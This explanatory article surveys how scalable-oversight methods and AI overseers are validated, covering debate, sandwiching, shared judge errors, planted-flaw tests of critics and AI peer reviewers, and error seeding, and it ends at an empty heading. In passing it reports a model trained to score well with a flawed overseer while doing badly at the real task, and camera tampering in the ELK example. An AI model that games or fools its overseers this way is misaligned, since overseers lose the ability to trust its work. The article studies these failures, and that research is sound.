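# Validating AI oversight when no human expert can supply the right answers

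## AI oversight and how it is tested against experts

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisors could not reliably judge unaided. People now have AI systems do whole research projects, write mathematical proofs and assess safety, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the results. Researchers normally test a method for making this decision by comparing its verdicts with those of experts who know the right answers. For some work no such expert exists, so researchers have proposed substitutes for this comparison, ranging from deliberately planted errors to mathematical theorems.

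Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an example of this judging in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave an AI agent the research question, six days and $3,000 worth of model use, then asked the original authors to grade the paper the agent wrote. One question was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried a handful of statistics computed from the model's internals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap".

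Checking the paper's figures would not have exposed the leap. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write and check papers, reports a similar result from a hand audit of four AI-written papers. Raters found one error among 559 entries for numbers and five among 150 entries for claims. The faulty claims typically covered a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested.

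An overseer is the person, model, or combination of the two that accepts or rejects an AI system's work. Nguyen was an overseer here, and so were the AI reviewing tools to which the agent sent its drafts. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that an overseer follows to reach a verdict. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the overseer being tested. In a test of the AI reviewers, Nguyen's grade would stand in for it. The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures this gap in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten of every eleven available game points.

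The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor in the 2016 sense could judge any particular item but is short of time. A supervisor in the 2022 sense might not be able to judge an item even with more time, which makes it difficult to score the overseer. The paper finds no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at the leading AI companies, so the evidence about them comes mostly from experiments.

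### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater gains by showing the judge flaws in the other's case, including flaws the judge could not have found alone. The method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with human debaters who had read a short story that the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge only brief, verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round. Theorists have proved guarantees for idealized forms of debate.

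In consultancy, one model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge questions it and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, with even odds that the consultant has to defend the wrong answer. This gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, but it also makes the baseline deliberately harsh. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one, the training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true. A consultant told to defend a wrong answer is the worst case of this. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid the consultant to concede. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of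 a consultancy judge, although a deployed model need not be wrong half the time.

### Sandwiching

To test an oversight protocol, researchers need a task that the overseer cannot judge reliably but somebody else can. Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* described how to set one up. The language model GPT-3 was trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but Cotra saw no obvious way to elicit that advice or to tell whether it was the best the model could give. The essay proposes choosing a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and then helping the less able group to reproduce the judgements of the more able one. For instance, people who cannot program would supervise a coding model, and their judgements would be compared with those of software engineers. People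 with only a dictionary to help them would supervise a translation model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this idea, known as sandwiching, into a procedure. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that neither non-experts nor the model, prompted in the obvious way, can do reliably. Non-experts then work with the model using the protocol being tested. They may not use any help from experts, including existing written material, and they keep revising their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers can change the protocol and repeat the cycle until they can say whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often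 and how harmfully such protocols fail.

Their own trial, at the AI company Anthropic, was a simpler version in which people just chatted with an assistant of 52 billion parameters. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept people from reading the whole story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it, and gave a confidence level for every answer. Only four people's results per task were counted.

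| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates; no time limit for QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than the people or the assistant alone, but worse than the experts. Some of their tactics were sensible. On MMLU, for example, they asked the assistant separately whether each answer option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, and checked for contradictions.

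Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in several ways. They used an existing answer key instead of experts. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics were working. That feedback isn't available when nobody knows the answer. Finally, they excluded the best participant on each task. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model, so neither could serve as a non-expert. Excluding them seems fair, but it makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant fails to help.

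The confidence figures show why the design needs experts, or at least their answer key, at the end. On MMLU, the assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The participants could not have discovered this overconfidence from the conversations alone. They sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they lacked the knowledge to check it, and the conversation also made them more confident in their answer.

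The MMLU half of the experiment is now out of date. Frontier models meet or exceed the human baseline on that test, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Researchers can still mark a current model's answers with the answer key, but the model no longer scores below the expert. They have moved the method to other tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough software expertise steer a model that writes a planning document for a program, and the measure of success is how close their supervision comes to an expert's.

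### Work that no expert can score

Sandwiching applies when an expert can score the overseer. Kirgis and colleagues also had such experts, but these graders had spent months on the research questions, needed days for a proper review, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team could manage only two papers this way.

Software can sometimes check work that no human expert can score. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He produced it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. Mathematicians cannot yet follow the argument, as Landymore (2026) reported eight days later in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but they know that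 it is correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent proof checkers accepted it, and that two further tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's standard mathematical library states it. The verification still relied on human experts, who had vetted that statement.

Oversight can also be checked against records instead of expert judgment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to the result files they should have come from. Human annotators judged that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. Certification establishes that a number came from the run the paper attributes it to, but the run may still be a bad experiment. Later events can settle other questions, as when an AI system predicts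 the outcome of an experiment and somebody then runs it. All of these checks address a narrower question than an expert would, and a person has to decide whether that question was the right one to ask.

Some tasks have no available source of correct answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, to fuzzy, where clear criteria are lacking. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are difficult because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, as it often is when researchers work out what a body of experiments implies. The paper's main example is an overall assessment of whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Researchers cannot measure this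 directly. They also cannot wait for events to correct a mistaken assessment, because that would mean deploying the system, and the event that revealed the mistake could be a catastrophe.

To study such tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using substitute tasks with known answers. One option is a task that is hard for a non-expert to supervise but easy for an expert, which amounts to sandwiching. Another is a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Both give the researcher known answers to score against, but they test the overseer on a different task from the one that matters.

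A single piece of work can contain parts of every kind. A program can trace the numbers in the agent's paper and rerun its code, but checking the paper's conclusion required a reader like Nguyen. If nobody had spent months on the question, there might have been no such reader.

### Validating an answer, an overseer or a protocol

The most modest aim of validation is to establish that a single answer is right, for example that a proof is correct or that a paper deserves rejection. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper. The human authors also rejected both papers, so the reviewer's final verdicts matched the experts'. The team still declined to say how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record as one with good judgement.

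An overseer's accuracy is a claim about a whole class of tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, offers a notation for testing AI systems that fits overseers as well. Let $\mu$ be one item of work from a class $M$, let $p_M$ be the distribution from which items come, and let $R(\pi,\mu)$ equal 1 if overseer $\pi$ gives the right verdict on $\mu$ and 0 if not. The accuracy of the overseer on the class is then

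$$A(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p_M}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]\,\big],$$

where the inner average allows for an overseer that does not always give the same verdict on the same item. Scoring any item requires ground truth, since otherwise nobody can say whether $R$ is 1 or 0. The result also depends on the mix of items. An overseer that rejects everything has an accuracy of 100% on a pile of bad papers and 50% on an even mix of good and bad ones, so a useful test needs both kinds and should report the two error rates separately. The 75.4% on MMLU is a figure of this sort. It describes four people, one assistant and one kind of exam question.

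A protocol that is reliable in general must also lead to right verdicts with other judges, on other subjects, and when the overseen systems are more capable. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally a prediction of future performance, and that the prediction is only as good as the test's external validity, meaning how far its conclusions hold outside the original setting. External validity is a particular worry for oversight protocols because the overseen system takes part in the procedure and may get better at misleading the judge. Michael and colleagues found signs that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy, so accuracy measured with one generation of models may not hold for the next. Bowman and colleagues wanted techniques that were reliable in this general sense, which non-experts could apply correctly at the first attempt,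 without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. They did not think their own results justified relying on plain conversation to oversee such models.

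## The argument that direct validation is impossible

Scoring an overseer requires ground truth, but oversight matters most on tasks where nobody seems to have it. Jan Leike (2023) described this as a dilemma in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI. A task for measuring progress in scalable oversight should come from the real world, so that the result is about something real. It should be too hard for people to judge directly, since otherwise they would not need assistance. It should also have ground truth, so that researchers can tell whether the assistance helped. But real tasks that people cannot judge do not come with ground truth, which Leike called "the whole problem".

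Researchers give the same reason for running sandwiching experiments. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, Yoav, Juan V and colleagues (2025) write that studying oversight directly on the tasks of interest is infeasible "by definition", because the researchers would not know whether the system had achieved its goal. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues named a different obstacle, which was that no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Better models remove that obstacle, but researchers still lack the right answers to check them against.

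Spelled out in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. To measure an overseer's accuracy on a class of tasks, somebody has to compare its verdicts with the correct verdicts on a sample of those tasks.
2. The tasks that most need oversight are ones on which no human expert can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.
3. If no expert can tell, nobody has the correct verdicts.
4. Any other judge that might supply them, such as a second model or an expert with an AI assistant, is itself an overseer whose accuracy on these tasks nobody has measured.
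5. The overseer's own records, including its verdicts, reasons and confidence, can look the same at very different levels of accuracy.

Conclusion: nobody can directly measure an overseer's accuracy on the tasks that most need oversight.

The fourth premise leads to a regress. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, describes "infinite monitoring chains", in which every judge needs a further judge. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to take the fifth premise seriously. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss, and approval can rise without any improvement in accuracy.

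### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 answers and accepts 80. If 76 of those 80 are right, one accepted answer in twenty is wrong, but if only 40 are right, half are wrong. The answers, the overseer's reasons and its stated confidence could be identical in both cases, so they can't show which case is real. Having the same overseer review another thousand answers would leave the same ambiguity.

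Even a little ground truth would help a lot in distinguishing the two worlds. If a trusted source marked ten of the accepted answers at random, all ten would be right more than half the time in the first world and about once in 2,000 tries in the second. The obstacle is the lack of such a source, not the size of the sample.

The example has a precedent in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which concerns AI systems that choose actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the predicted future looks good whatever really happens. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one world in which a diamond is safe and another in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft.

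An experiment by Yoav and colleagues used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gave a clue, and a simulated partner then guessed words until it hit a forbidden one. The overseer was a short program deliberately built to ignore two of the four forbidden words. One model was trained only to score well with this overseer, while another also had an incentive to do badly at the real game. The overseer credited the first model's clues with an average of 4.22 correct guesses and the second's with 4.00, but the true averages were 2.78 and 1.73. The researchers could measure the true averages because they also had an overseer that checked all four forbidden words.

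### Errors that all judges share

A panel of judges looks like a way out, since judges who err independently will seldom all make the same mistake. But Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. In their model, judge $j$ gives response $a$ to some prompt the score

$$r_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a).$$

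Here $q(a)$ is the true quality of response $a$, $b_j$ is the judge's general generosity on that prompt, and $e_j(a)$ is the judge's error about that response. The errors average to zero over the candidate responses.

Each error splits into the panel's average error $\bar e(a)$ and the judge's departure from that average. The departures make the judges disagree, and they cancel when somebody averages the scores. The average error survives. To see how far apart the two can be, suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another, and that the $J$ judges are equally generous. If $D$ is their disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of their scores from the panel's mean, then

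$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement among judges does not measure the error they share. If ten judges have a shared error of variance 1 and no individual errors, they agree perfectly, and averaging their scores leaves the error variance at 1. If they instead have only individual errors of variance 1, their expected disagreement is 0.9, but averaging reduces the error variance to 0.1, so the panel that disagrees is more accurate.

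Judges' scores alone cannot establish the quality of responses. For any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the responses, adding it to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose three judges give response X scores of 8, 8 and 7, and response Y scores of 4, 4 and 3. X might have a quality of 8 and Y a quality of 4, with the third judge a little strict. Alternatively, the qualities might be reversed, and a bias shared by all three judges might add four points to X and take four from Y, say because X sounds more confident. Both accounts fit every score. To choose between them, a researcher needs either outside information about quality, called an anchor, or a further assumption about the errors. The worry is also practical, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten language-model judges carried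 only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

If the anchor is just another, stronger judge, its error enters every comparison with the panel and can't be distinguished from an error that the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. They recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a model. Two models that they compared as possible anchors ranked answers to school mathematics problems somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation was −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an exact checker is least likely to exist.

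Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found the same kind of limit in judges that choose the better of two answers. Such judges often favour elaborate writing. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, picked the more elaborate answer in every pair whose content was equally good. This bias cannot be estimated from the judge's choices alone and then subtracted, because the choices reveal only the sum of an answer's quality and the bonus it gets for elaboration, and any split between the two fits equally well. In 48 sets of real judgements, even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. Several of the strongest models showed no such bias, but the comparisons alone could not have established that either.

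Two remedies did work. One was to use a small number of trusted labels, and the other was to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The second works because the researcher already knows that the two versions are equally good, which is a modest anchor.

### Where the premises fail

For some tasks, people can obtain the correct verdicts even though no expert can supply the answers. In Leike's example, a spectator who understands none of the strategy in a chess game can still see who won. Likewise, proof checkers accepted the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians could follow it. In other cases, the correct answer becomes known only later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887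 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have given the wrong verdict, but experiments could still establish the right one. For assessments of scheming, though, waiting for such a correction is too dangerous.

Knowledge can also be spread among people none of whom could answer alone. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, imagine a diagnosis question whose options belong to different branches of medicine. Researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the disease falls in that specialist's field. A cardiologist who says no has ruled out an option without knowing the diagnosis. A system that answers correctly never chooses the ruled-out option. With four options, a system that answers wrongly chooses it a third of the time, because the random choice of specialist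 makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If there are $K$ options and the system avoids the ruled-out one on a share $q$ of these questions, its accuracy is

$$A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

A system that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions is therefore right on about 70% of them. At that accuracy, this estimate needs nearly four times as many questions to be as precise as one from an answer key.

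The method could distinguish the two worlds. If the 80 accepted answers came from four-option questions, the specialists would rule out an option on about 60 of them. The overseer would have accepted a ruled-out option about once in the first world and about ten times in the second. But the method requires a list of options that includes the right answer and a reliable specialist for each option, and the conclusion of an open-ended research project has neither.

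Even when no expert can supply an answer, an expert may still be able to check one. Leike notes that a person who would never have found a bug in a large program can often confirm it once a model names the line and an input that triggers it. A confirmed bug provides ground truth that accepting the program was a mistake, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a bug.

Comparisons between judges have the same asymmetry. When two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one is wrong, and Corrada-Emmanuel uses such disagreements to bound the judges' accuracy without an answer key. Records can therefore sometimes rule out high accuracy, so the fifth premise is too strong if it means that records are never informative. But it holds for the mistakes that matter most here, which are the ones judges share, because shared mistakes produce no disagreement.

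The first premise withstands objections better. A model's judgements can stand in for some of the correct verdicts, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct verdicts needed by more than half. In scalable oversight, the judge is usually weaker than the system it judges.

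The argument therefore holds for fewer tasks than its premises suggest. It applies only to tasks where software can't check the answer, later events won't reveal it in time, and the work can't be broken down into questions that specialists can answer. Much of the judgement involved in assessing an AI system's safety is of this kind.

### What indirect evidence has to assume

The conclusion rules out only direct measurement, which scientists often do without. Burden notes that gravity and intelligence are both constructs, meaning quantities that researchers infer from their effects rather than observe. Researchers could likewise infer an overseer's reliability on unanswerable tasks from its performance on tasks they can score. They could also examine how a piece of work came about instead of the work itself, a distinction that Joe Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research*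 (2025). Carlsmith thinks conceptual research needs this approach most, because having people think about such research is a relatively weak way to evaluate it.

To make an inference of this kind, we need a reason to believe that the test measures the right thing. Burden gives the example of an intelligence test that works well on people. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs cannot read, so the score would be little evidence of the dog's intelligence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows a similar problem with AI judges. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it is reading, so rates measured on one agent's work may not hold for another's.

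Yoav and colleagues argue that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to carry over to the real task should explain how the protocol makes up for the overseer's weakness, and why it would also do so on that task. In their Codenames experiment, a second model pointed out forbidden words that a clue might suggest. With this help, an overseer that ignored some of the forbidden words did as well as a flawless one. Another overseer considered every word but underestimated how strongly the clue suggested some of the forbidden ones. The criticisms did not correct this, because the overseer misjudged them too. Whether the result applies to human overseers depends on which weakness they have.

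Every proposed substitute for the missing answers relies on an assumption that the missing answers would be needed to test fully:

- Planted flaws, which were Leike's own response to the dilemma, stand in for natural ones only if overseers catch both at similar rates.
- Answers that the world supplies later or elsewhere are informative if an overseer is about as accurate on questions that events never settle.
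- A lack of contradictions is reassuring only if wrong answers tend to contradict one another.
- Treating coherence as a sign of truth assumes that the most coherent set of answers is the true one, and not a consistent mistake.
- Experiments with weaker models support a forecast if the trend they reveal continues at larger capability gaps.
- Theorems about debate assume a judgement oracle, a source of correct human answers to the small questions into which a debate breaks a large one.
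- Defining correctness as idealized human judgement assumes that people can find out today, at least roughly, what they would conclude with more time, information and help.
- Agreement between different methods counts as strong evidence if the methods seldom make the same mistake.

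## Planting known flaws and counting how many are caught

A researcher who deliberately damages a piece of work knows that the damaged version is worse than the original, however good or bad the original was. A planted flaw is an error that the researcher puts in on purpose at a recorded place, and an overseer's detection rate is the share of planted flaws it finds. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) explains that although the task has no labels, each original and its damaged version form a pair in which the damaged one is very probably worse.

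Planting flaws works better when researchers can be confident that a change makes the work worse. In an overall assessment of whether an AI system is scheming, they can be confident of this if they misreport a number or delete a control experiment, but not if they reverse the conclusion, because the original conclusion may have been wrong. Planted flaws therefore test whether an overseer notices defects in evidence and reasoning, but they don't directly test whether it can recognise a false conclusion.

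### A randomized trial with perturbed answers

In the 2023 talk that set out the dilemma about missing ground truth, Leike proposed a trial and credited the idea to William Saunders. It runs as follows:

1. Researchers collect questions that people really asked an assistant such as ChatGPT, together with its answers.
2. Somebody changes each answer for the worse. Repairing a flaw would also give a pair of known order, but introducing one is usually easier.
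3. The researchers make sure that the flaws are subtle. If people write them, the researchers can discard the ones that other people find. AI systems may be able to write subtler ones.
4. Each evaluator sees either the original or the flawed answer, chosen at random, and never both. Comparing the two would make the flaw easy to spot, and in real use nobody has an undamaged copy.
5. Some evaluators work alone and others use the oversight technique under test.
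6. The evaluators decide whether the answer is the original or, better, try to find the flaw.

The difference in success between assisted and unassisted evaluators measures how much the technique helps. Asking evaluators to identify the planted flaw is better than asking them to tell the damaged version from the original. They would get the second question right half the time by guessing, and an original with flaws of its own could reasonably be mistaken for a damaged version.

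OpenAI had already run a trial like this on summaries. Some came from a model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. In all three groups, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. When an audience member asked whether the planted flaws were less subtle than the ones in the model's summaries, Leike conceded that people tend to plant flaws that are not hard to find.

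### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted flaws both to train an overseer and to test it. Contractors for OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that comments on errors in code.

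Two contractors comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code often disagreed about which critique was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on unplanted bugs that ChatGPT had made and a rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these to human ones 63% of the time. The team then ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critiques marked "flawless" answers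 down that far only 6% of the time.

In another test, however, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. One solution had passed a set of automatic tests and the other had failed. Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'" and pointed out that the good results on planted bugs came from the same kind of bugs that the critic had trained on. CriticGPT also learned during training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so a critic can catch more planted flaws while reporting fewer flaws of other kinds.

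### Planted errors in scientific papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used the same method to test AI systems that review whole papers, planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers from a list of 62 error types. General-purpose models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, then caught 71 of the 100, while the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30.

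Together, the systems caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration and about whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

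Litvak did not measure false positives, meaning complaints about things that are not wrong. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Those that did not match a planted error could be sound criticisms of the original papers or mistakes by the system.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, added a control for this. They had AI models plant 357 errors, of four types and three levels of severity, in copies of 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Each paper had one copy without planted errors and three copies with them, nearly all of which contained one error of each type. Twelve systems reviewed the papers. The two with the highest totals were GPT-5.5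 with long, detailed instructions and Skepthical, the team's own tool, which runs calculations and retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites.

| Field and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All planted errors | Complaints on clean copies judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 3.4% |
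| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

The totals depend on the mix of errors, which Zubeldia and colleagues chose to be nearly even. If half of the real errors in astrophysics papers were faulty citations and the other types shared the rest equally, GPT-5.5's total would fall from 61.3% to about 47%. Detection also depended on the severity of the errors, though the strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The instructions mattered too. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, detection rates in astrophysics ranged from 11.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60.5% for GPT-5.5.

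The false-positive figures are less reliable than the detection rates. A "clean" copy has no planted errors, but it may still contain the original authors' mistakes. Someone therefore has to judge whether each complaint about it is justified, which is the problem planting was meant to avoid. Zubeldia and colleagues used software checks and panels of AI models to make these judgments.

Leaving out false positives would be worse, since a reviewer that objects to everything has a perfect detection rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found models fairly close to this extreme when they reviewed code that describes computer circuits, whose correctness can usually be checked by simulation. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

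Planted errors also need checking, because a reviewer that correctly ignores a harmless change is still scored as missing an error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a model plant errors in papers from eight fields, and the best reviewing system caught 71.6% of them. When the team examined 40 of the planted errors by hand, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

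### Estimating how many flaws remain

A detection rate describes the overseer. To decide whether to accept a piece of work, people also want to know how many flaws are left in it, and software testers have a method for estimating this, called error seeding. Suppose testers plant $S$ flaws and reviewers find $s$ of them. If the reviewers also find $n$ natural flaws, the estimated number of natural flaws is

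$$\hat N=n\,\frac{S}{s}.$$

If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted flaws and 14 natural ones, the estimated total is 14 × 100/70 = 20 natural flaws, of which six remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that both kinds of flaw are equally easy to find. Let $d_p$ be the detection rate for planted flaws and $d_n$ the rate for natural ones. With $N$ natural flaws, reviewers find about $N d_n$ of them, so

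$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{d_n}{d_p}.$$

If reviewers find only 20% of natural flaws, the same 14 imply a total of 70, and 56 remain.

The assumption matters just as much when a reviewer finds nothing, because that is when people are most inclined to accept the work. Suppose a paper has five serious flaws and the reviewer's chances of finding each are independent. A reviewer that finds 70% of such flaws would miss all five in about one paper in 400, while one that finds 20% would miss all five in about one paper in three.

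In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own machine-learning papers. Their checker, built on GPT-5, found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. They also ran the checker on published papers. In 60 of these it reported 316 mistakes, and the team confirmed 263. If the checker finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, error seeding gives an estimated total of 263/0.6, or about 438, leaving 175 unfound. If it finds natural mistakes only half as often, about 614 remain unfound. Bianchi and colleagues treat the checker's count as a conservative lower estimate, which does not require the two rates to be equal.

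Somebody also had to check each reported mistake to produce the confirmed count. Checking is usually easier than finding the mistakes, but it only works if a person can recognise a real mistake when a model points it out.

Litvak suggests making a separate estimate for each type of error. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one type, researchers would assume that there are ten times as many real errors of that type as reviewers find. This corrects for an unrealistic mix of planted errors, but it still assumes that planted and real errors of the same type are equally hard to catch. It also fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero.

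### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The best evidence on whether planted flaws are as hard to catch as real ones comes from giving the same reviewers both kinds in the same work. Mahmud did this with 42 circuit designs. Each had one version with a bug that a code-writing model had made by accident and another with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve AI reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. One plausible reason is that a planted change alters one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code written to look right throughout.

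A gap of this size barely affects the estimated total but badly distorts the estimate of how many bugs were missed. Given 100 real bugs, reviewers with these rates would find about 94 and miss about six. An estimate based on the planted bugs would put the number missed at fewer than two.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap in ordinary software. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed bugs and false alarms, the best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. This evidence is weaker because the typical code change under review was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones, and scores fell steeply with length. In addition, a program labelled the real bugs by treating whatever code a later fix had changed as the location of a bug.

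Planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe than ChatGPT's own and harder for people to catch. But their sample of natural bugs included only those a rater had already caught, so the comparison left out any that people tend to miss.

#### Traces of the edit

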